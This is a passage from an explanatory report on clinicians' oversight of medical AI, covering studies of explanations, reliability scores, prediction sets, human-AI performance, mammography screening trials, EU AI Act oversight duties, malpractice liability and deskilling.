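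Validation doesn't identify which patients a model is wrong about, but an explanation can sometimes expose a plain mistake. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied AICare, a system that displays a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. One chief physician noticed that its written summary cited digestive disease when the value for that item in the data was zero, so she could reject that reasoning at once.

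An absurd explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt a prediction, but a plausible one is a much weaker reason to believe it, because wrong predictions can have plausible explanations too. The experiments suggest that clinicians have trouble discounting such explanations.

### Biased models, with and without heat maps

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, a randomised study called *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

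The clinicians assessed some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The biased models favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, heart failure for those with a body mass index of 30 or more, and COPD when the X-ray was blurred. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

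| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy would have stayed near that level if the heat maps had let them recognise and ignore the biased predictions. The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased predictions, and even that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives little reason to expect heat maps to prevent most of the harm.

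The losses were also much larger than the gains. At these rates, if one in five predictions shown without a heat map came from a biased model, its harm would cancel the benefit of the other four. The study tested only one style of explanation and used written cases. Clinicians who had practised reading heat maps might have done better.

### Persuasion in both directions

Written explanations can make bad advice more convincing. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated working paper, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 diagnostic cases each, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw reasons for it. The reasons raised students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

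Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2 points. But by their own figures, the gain should be smaller:

(0.734 × 4.3) − (0.266 × 4.6) = 1.9 points

Leaving out the second term gives 3.2, so they may have forgotten to subtract the harm. If the effects stayed the same, explanations would improve accuracy only when the advice was right more than about 52% of the time. Many sepsis alerts are right much less often than that, but nobody knows whether explaining an alert to a nurse would have the same effect as explaining a diagnosis to a student.

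Advice with an explanation had the largest effect on the students who were least sure of the diagnosis beforehand. It raised their accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when the advice was wrong. Explanations may therefore most influence the clinicians who are least able to judge them.

Other experiments found that explanations made little difference to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only 15.7% of the studies they examined as more reliable, including this one.

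A positive result may also provide no evidence about whether clinicians can spot errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians follow that advice more often would have counted as a success.

A hospital that wants to know whether its staff read explanations could borrow a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. For ten cases, the researchers left the AI's recommended insulin dose unchanged but shuffled the list of factors given to explain it, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians follow a dose just as often when the reasons for it are shuffled, they aren't using the reasons to check it.

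### Different clinicians, different effects

Explanations can make some clinicians perform worse without this showing in the average. Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. In the second round they also saw a model's estimate, and in the third they saw both the estimate and an explanation, which showed parts of the current image beside similar parts of images from the training data.

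The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant. Six participants did better with explanations than with the estimate alone and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse:

| Participant's comment | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| It helped to see which area the model was using | 7.1 days better |
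| The heat maps and boxes were confusing | 0.2 days better |
| Proof of accuracy would be explanation enough | 0.4 days worse |
| The explanations made the participant lose interest in the model's view | 4.4 days worse |
| It was interesting to see how the AI reached its answer | 4.6 days worse |

Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve more, but the researchers asked only afterwards, so a hospital couldn't use the answer to decide who should see explanations.

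Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the study had only ten participants and some changes were very small. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for part of the improvement. The participants also normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, not by judging an image by eye. Still, the model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants had room to improve, and explanations didn't reliably help them do so.

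Participants became slightly more confident when they saw explanations, even though their accuracy didn't significantly improve. The same thing happened with AICare. Zhu and colleagues had 16 nephrology and obstetrics staff, from students to chief physicians, assess five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary table of the same data. Average confidence was 3.71 out of 5 with AICare and 3.29 with the table, a statistically significant difference.

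The researchers compared accuracy for only eight participants. Accuracy rose from 62.5% (25 of 40 judgements correct) to 72.5% (29 of 40), a difference that chance could easily produce. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%. With so few people, these changes are not good evidence that experience matters.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to clinicians' ability to check the AI's evidence. In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more often than junior ones, although only three junior clinicians had usable recordings. But AICare provided predictions, charts and written advice together, so any of these could have raised confidence. The researchers didn't report whether confidence rose more for correct judgements than for wrong ones. If it rose equally for both, clinicians may have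 become less likely to seek a second opinion when they needed one.

In a study reported by DHInsights, a digital health publication, adding a language model's explanations to predictions did not make physicians significantly more accurate. But with the explanations, their confidence more closely matched whether they were right. That could be useful because a doctor who knows she might be wrong can order another test.

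### Probabilities and familiar patients

An estimate of reliability avoids some of the problems with explanations because a clinician doesn't have to interpret the model's reasons. The simplest estimate is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, but this is a poor guide if the model is badly calibrated.

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A display could show 20% whether 400 of 2,000 similar patients had the outcome or 2 of 10 did. A neural network can also output a very high probability for a patient unlike anyone in its training data.

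Some systems therefore add a separate score for how familiar the patient is to the model. Ventura and colleagues showed their British participants a reliability score based on whether the network processed a skin lesion in the same way as similar lesions from its training data. One lesion had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. A clinician who saw both scores would have reason to question a prediction that otherwise looked almost certain.

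All the participants saw the reliability scores, so the study can't show whether the scores helped. The researchers varied what participants learned beforehand. Some saw that a small rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the predictions. This was the only information that reliably affected how closely participants' trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance.

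Myers and colleagues (2020) describe an "unreliability score" for clinical risk models in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*. They tested it on records from more than 40,000 patients with heart attacks or related conditions. The model was less accurate for patients with high scores and ranked them less well by risk. A hospital could use such a score to suppress or flag predictions it shouldn't rely on. The study used past records, so it doesn't show whether doctors would make better decisions if they saw the score.

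### Accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues that physicians should see how well a system did on earlier cases like the current one. The paper bases this on an experiment with 272 participants. Telling them the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar cases did.

The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), examined judgments about income, not clinical decisions. US adults recruited online used census data such as age, job and education to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 people, and the AI was wrong about eight of them.

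| Information shown | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. They also did slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by always following the AI. Showing the AI's ordinary confidence score helped about as much as showing its accuracy on similar cases, so the experiment doesn't show that hospitals need anything more elaborate.

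Behzad and colleagues found similar cases by training a second model on the first one's mistakes. This second model sorted people into groups, and each participant saw how often the first model had been right about the relevant group. The second model predicted whether the first would be right with only 66% accuracy. A hospital would need to check such a signal on its own patients, as it would the original model.

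The researchers also chose the AI's eight errors so that the signals gave a useful warning for four of them and were misleadingly high for the other four. This showed what happens when the signal itself is wrong:

| Change in the odds of following a wrong prediction, compared with seeing the prediction only | Signal was low | Signal was high |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence | 39% lower | 2.8 times as high |
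| Accuracy on similar cases | 45% lower | 1.9 times as high |

People used both the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases, but they followed these signals even when they were misleading. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow the wrong prediction than people who saw no signal. They did somewhat better than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The original results don't support Gurney and colleagues' claim that accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable" in these cases.

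Some of the benefit may not carry over to a hospital. Participants had ten practice cases and found out after every judgement whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to trust the signal. A doctor who sees a reliability score beside a predicted one-year risk of death would have to wait a year for the same feedback.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A model can also show uncertainty by listing every plausible diagnosis. Conformal prediction builds these lists so that they contain the right diagnosis for a chosen share of patients. It works with any model that gives each diagnosis a probability.

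Suppose a hospital wants the list to be right for 80% of patients with respiratory failure:

1. The hospital finds patients with known diagnoses whose records the developers did not use for training. In this small example there are nine.
2. It records the probability the model gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. From highest to lowest, these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
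3. It adds one to the number of patients and takes 80% of the total, rounding up if necessary. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
4. It takes the eighth probability on the list, 0.30, as the cutoff. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Pneumonia |
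| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | Pneumonia or heart failure |
| C | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | All three |

If a new patient comes from the same population as the first nine, the probability the model gives her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with theirs. It is at or above the cutoff in eight of those places, so the set has an 80% chance of containing the right diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

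A doctor can learn more from these sets than from a single best guess for each patient. For patient A, she would have one diagnosis to confirm. For patient B, she would need a test that separates pneumonia from heart failure. For patient C, the model has hardly narrowed the possibilities.

However, the 80% applies to all patients together, not to each one. Out of 1,000 patients, the sets might contain the right diagnosis for 765 of 900 typical patients but only 35 of 100 unusual ones, which still totals 800. A hospital can run the procedure separately for each group it is worried about, if it has enough patients in each.

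Nine patients are also far too few in practice. The guarantee is an average over all the groups of nine that the hospital might have drawn. With any one group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 97%. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%.

The guarantee also fails if new patients or their data differ from those used to set the cutoff. When the file format changed in the Toronto kidney trial, a cutoff based on the old images would no longer have given the guaranteed coverage. A hospital therefore has to keep comparing the sets with patients' final diagnoses.

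### Checking an answer

Explanations are most useful when they let someone check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a survey of experiments, found that in most cases explanations did not enable people and AI together to outperform either alone, unless the explanation helped people verify the answer (cited in Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, 2024).

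An explanation that is just as convincing when the model is wrong can persuade a doctor but can't help her check the answer. Suppose a model is right about 70 of every 100 patients, and its explanation looks convincing for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. When a doctor finds an explanation convincing, the chance that the answer is right is still only 70%, though she may feel surer of it.

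Now suppose the explanation looks convincing for 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. It will convince her for 63 right answers and nine wrong ones, so a convincing explanation now means an 88% chance that the answer is right. An unconvincing one lowers the chance to 25%. A hospital can measure how often explanations convince clinicians by showing them explanations for both right and wrong answers, without telling them which are which.

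Solomon and colleagues tried to give doctors a way to check an AI's chest X-ray diagnoses. Their method displays each diagnosis with four X-rays that physicians have confirmed show the same condition. If the AI predicts fluid around the lungs, for example, a doctor can compare the new X-ray with four confirmed cases without having to know how the AI works.

In one study, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three under each of four conditions. The AI was wrong about a third of the images.

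| Help with the X-ray | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four comparison images | 69% | 27% |

The 70% that Solomon and colleagues describe as the highest overall accuracy covers only the images the AI got right. Across all the images, physicians were right about 55% of the time with the comparison images and 52% with the diagnosis alone, a gap that chance could explain. The comparison images did not help physicians catch the AI's errors, since their accuracy on the images the AI got wrong was 27% with or without the comparison images.

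Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because they did about as well on those images without its help. Those images were also harder. Physicians without AI got only 24% of them right, so many may not have known what to look for even when shown examples.

The choice of examples may also have limited the method. If the AI wrongly predicts fluid around the lungs, the physician sees four X-rays showing fluid but none showing the condition the patient has. Adding examples of the most likely alternative would give her possible evidence against the AI's answer. This approach doesn't work for predicting a patient's risk of dying within a year, because there is no finding to compare. For such predictions, clinicians have to rely mainly on how the model has performed in similar patients.

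## The clinician's part in the final decision

The usual safeguard against a model's remaining errors is to leave the final decision to a clinician. Gitau cites a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and regulators in the United States and Europe recommend that clinicians review a model's output. How well this protects patients depends on what the clinician can add to the prediction and how the hospital divides the work.

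### What a clinician can add

A clinician often has information the model lacks. If a patient's heart is racing because he has just climbed the stairs, a sepsis model that receives only the heart rate may raise its estimate of his risk, but a nurse who saw him arrive can discount the increase. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper about diabetes care, argues that AI can't currently replace clinicians, partly because clinicians can interpret data and stay aware of the wider situation. This argument is weaker for tasks such as reading mammograms, where the radiologist and the model work from much the same image.

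Clinicians also have to consider what a patient wants. Suppose a model correctly estimates that two women each have a 20% risk of their cancer returning, and a drug would lower that risk to 14% but cause months of nausea. One woman may accept the nausea for that reduction, and the other may not.

This is a good reason to leave the decision to the doctor and the patient, but a patient's preferences don't justify changing the estimate. If the second woman declines the drug, her risk is still 20%. Information that the model lacks can justify a different estimate.

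Finally, someone has to explain the decision and answer for it. Patients often want a physician to oversee AI, according to the diabetes paper. But a clinician who is held responsible for an error may still be unable to notice it.

### Why the final say may protect patients poorly

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents on algorithms such as those used to help judges decide whom to release before trial. He found that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Green argues that such policies give false reassurance, because agencies can adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame front-line staff for its errors. He also cites some contrary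 evidence, a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Green also discusses a court that allowed judges to use a risk score only with human oversight. He argues that if the court wouldn't allow the score without oversight, there is little evidence for allowing it with oversight. This argument is too strong for much of medicine. Nobody would let Sepsis Watch prescribe antibiotics by itself, but its alerts are useful because a physician examines the patient before treatment. Green's argument applies better to predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a patient will die within a year.

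*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) makes a similar case about medicine and proposes designs that would support clinicians' vigilance. Clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors, according to AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality.

Careful checking also takes a lot of time. Suppose a model is wrong about one patient in 100 and a proper check takes five minutes. Clinicians who caught every error would spend more than eight hours on checks for each one. If they caught only half, they would spend nearly 17 hours for each error caught. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden of assistive AI on physicians "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

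Green would make institutions responsible for oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that staff can oversee it as planned, and the public would have to approve its use. A hospital that followed this advice would test the model both alone and with its clinicians using it.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price has proposed giving clinicians clear and limited roles for now. Regulators would later evaluate models as tools that can work without constant oversight. That would matter most where clinicians are scarce, because a clinic there may have no doctor available to check the model carefully.

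### How people and AI perform together

People working with an AI should do better than the AI alone if they add useful knowledge, and worse if they oversee it poorly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to find out which happens. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

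Each result is a Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is ten points, a g of 0.64 means a gain of 6.4 points.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
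| The better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but when it was better than they were, their final say usually made the result worse than the AI's own. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns with an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
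| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This would fit the fetal age study, where participants improved with the model's help but still did worse than the model alone.

These results don't justify removing clinicians whenever a model scores higher. Many of the participants were students or people recruited online, and most experiments didn't let them examine a patient, which is a clinician's main advantage. The researchers also identified the better performer after seeing the results, when chance may have inflated its score, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand.

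Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 newer papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain. The researchers also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide to a tool such as a risk score.

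In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the better results. The earlier analysis included only three experiments in which researchers had assigned people and AI separate parts in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work helps.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

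A clinician can record a judgement before seeing the model's output, then make a final decision after seeing it. The output can't influence her first judgement, and the hospital can later count how often she corrected an error or abandoned a correct answer. Clinicians in the middle ear study worked in this order and corrected far more errors than they introduced. The study didn't test the reverse order, so it can't show whether judging first was better.

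Clinicians who assess a patient before seeing the model's score need time for a second look, and some may stick to a first answer that is wrong. Assessing the patient first is also impossible for most sepsis alerts. Sepsis Watch reassesses every patient each hour, and no physician could do the same before each score appeared.

If the model shows its result before the clinician decides, it can draw attention to something nobody was looking for. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software marked suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with its help and in 40.4% without it. In a trial at four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted staff shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes.

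Clinicians may stop looking where the model has marked nothing. In an experiment that Sánchez also describes, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI. The researchers had chosen a set with unusually many AI errors, so the loss in ordinary screening would be smaller overall. Still, a hospital that uses AI prompts should check what happens to cases without a prompt.

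### Making clinicians stop and think

Software can also make people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

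These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. The participants weren't clinicians choosing treatments, so the experiment gives a reason to try such designs in a hospital but is weaker evidence of how well they would work there.

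Duke limits high-risk alerts to four an hour, so a 30-second pause before each would take only two minutes of a nurse's time per hour. On a system with dozens of alerts, staff might learn to click through the pause without thinking.

Small details of the software could push clinicians to agree with a model. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, she has to document her reasons for not doing a biopsy. If she can accept a suggestion with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she has a reason to accept it unrelated to the patient. Gitau recommends requiring documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the record, and making it easy to disagree.

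### Using the model as an extra reader

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and a model can serve as a third reader. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to conventional reading.

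Independent readers catch more cases because they make different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and a model each detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their errors are unrelated:

Cancers missed by both = 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

Healthy women flagged by at least one = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

Missed cancers fall from 20% to 4%, but false alarms almost double. The group discussion is meant to remove most of the false alarms before anyone calls a woman back, and it takes specialists' time. In practice, missed cancers would fall by less, because readers and models tend to miss some of the same ones.

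Hiding the model's result until the radiologists have finished reading prevents the loss of attention seen in the British experiment, but it also means the model can't save them any time.

### Leaving the clear cases to the model

A model can save more time if it decides the cases it handles well and leaves the rest to clinicians. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, learns how to divide the cases this way. For each past patient, it needs the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image or the model's code.

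Suppose the model was right for 99% of past patients with scores below 0.1, and clinicians were right for 97%. The model would then decide new cases with scores in that range. If the model was right for only 60% of past patients with scores near 0.5, and clinicians were right for 85%, a clinician would decide new cases with similar scores.

In a calculation from past UK mammogram records, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians in those records had read every case, and they might perform differently if they saw only the difficult ones.

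The Swedish breast screening trial, MASAI, tested a more cautious division of work between AI and radiologists on real patients. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second also read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images.

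Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported what happened to the women over the next two years. ecancer, a cancer news site, gives the counts:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
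| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights a 12% fall in interval cancers. Chance could explain this, since the plausible range runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

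The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen to 338 ÷ 431, or 78%, because AI-supported screening found more cancers. It found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Chance may account for some of the remaining 65. Others might have appeared after more than two years, and some might never have made the woman ill. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

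The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a hospital can safely give some of a clinician's work to a model. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group relied on the AI alone.

A Spanish study went further by testing a strategy in which no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI classified as low risk, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help. Between 2022 and 2024, 31,301 women took part, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study's abstract, reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. However, the share of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had been willing to accept.

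A model can work without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software checked images of the retina for damage, with no specialist review. The software's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, which met the trial's targets. Such software could be worthwhile if patients would otherwise have no eye examination.

If nobody reads the low-risk cases, errors among them go unnoticed. A hospital would have to read about 3,000 of these cases and find no visible cancer to be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. It would have to repeat this after any change to the model or the scanners.

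Cost can also be a reason not to automate fully. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated that AI alone would miss the fewest cancers but produce 4,097 false positives, and that using AI to assist radiologists would be better value. These estimates come from a simulation and depend on local prices and the accuracy it assumed.

### What the EU AI Act will require

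The EU's AI Act treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output.

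Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, including hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and report serious incidents. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, takes this to mean that the staff in charge need the technical means to adapt a system or switch it off. A nurse who can only dismiss alerts one at a time wouldn't have that power.

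In July 2026 the EU delayed these duties. According to Sánchez, they will apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For stand-alone high-risk systems on a separate list, the date is 2 December 2027.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial Sánchez describes, wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course.

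A hospital could also comply on paper by having someone approve each recommendation without examining it. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override a model, but warns that the rate is hard to interpret. For example, suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients on a yes-or-no question, and a clinician overrides 100 predictions at random. Her override rate matches the model's error rate, but on average she replaces 90 correct answers and corrects only ten errors, which lowers the number of correct answers from 900 to 820. The hospital therefore has to check whether the overrides were right as well as count them.

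### How the fear of lawsuits affects clinicians

A clinician who disagrees with a model also has to consider what a court might think. In the March 2026 preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 282 people act as jurors in an invented malpractice case.

In the case, a 50-year-old had signs of a stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that can worsen bleeding and suffered permanent brain damage. Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

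| Radiologist's procedure | Jurors who thought she had failed in her duty of care |
|---|---|
| One reading, with the AI's result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| Two readings, without and then with the AI's result | 74 of 140 (53%) |

In both versions, the patient suffered the same injury and the radiologist rejected the same correct warning. Jurors were apparently more forgiving in the two-reading version because the radiologist had first reached her own conclusion. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the share for two readings was close to the share in cases without AI.

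Hospitals may therefore prefer to have clinicians judge first, for legal reasons. That would be good if this order is also more accurate, but the experiment didn't test accuracy. Its participants answered online after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case. The experiment also didn't show how jurors would react if the AI had missed the bleeding too.

According to AJMC, earlier research found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist for a wrong reading if the AI had made the same mistake. A doctor who is unsure may therefore feel safer agreeing with the model, even when her own judgement is as good. If many doctors do this, leaving the final decision to them will correct fewer errors than its supporters expect.

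Sánchez cites an opinion article in which Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims involving AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the software produced it. A doctor who writes "normal temperature, no sign of infection, will check again in an hour" gives a court and the hospital something to assess. To avoid favouring agreement, hospitals would have to ask for reasons whether doctors accept or reject the recommendation.

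### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

A clinician can catch a model's errors only if she can still do the task herself. Gitau points out that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to AI will see fewer cells, and may gradually lose the skill they need to recognise the AI's mistakes.

The main evidence comes from the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres began using software that marks possible adenomas. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

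Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other causes are possible. Sánchez lists a general trend, seasonal variation and a change in the kind of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, points out that the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies after they introduced the software, so the doctors may have been more tired. The study also can't show whether any loss of skill would last, or whether it happens in other specialties.

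Even a real loss could be worth accepting if doctors nearly always have the software. In the randomised trial, it raised detection by 14.4 percentage points, while the Polish doctors' detection without it fell by 6.0 points. If both figures held in one hospital, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than about 29% of colonoscopies:

6.0 ÷ (14.4 + 6.0) = 0.29

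This calculation combines data from different countries and patients, so it is only a rough guide. It also assumes that the software keeps working as intended. If an update made the software worse, doctors who had come to depend on it would be less likely to notice and less able to manage without it.

Clinicians might preserve the skill by regularly practicing without AI or by judging each case before seeing the output, though nobody has shown that either works. Sánchez proposes that departments regularly test how well their clinicians perform unaided. Departments would have to pool their clinicians' results, because an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it, more than most doctors could perform in a few months.
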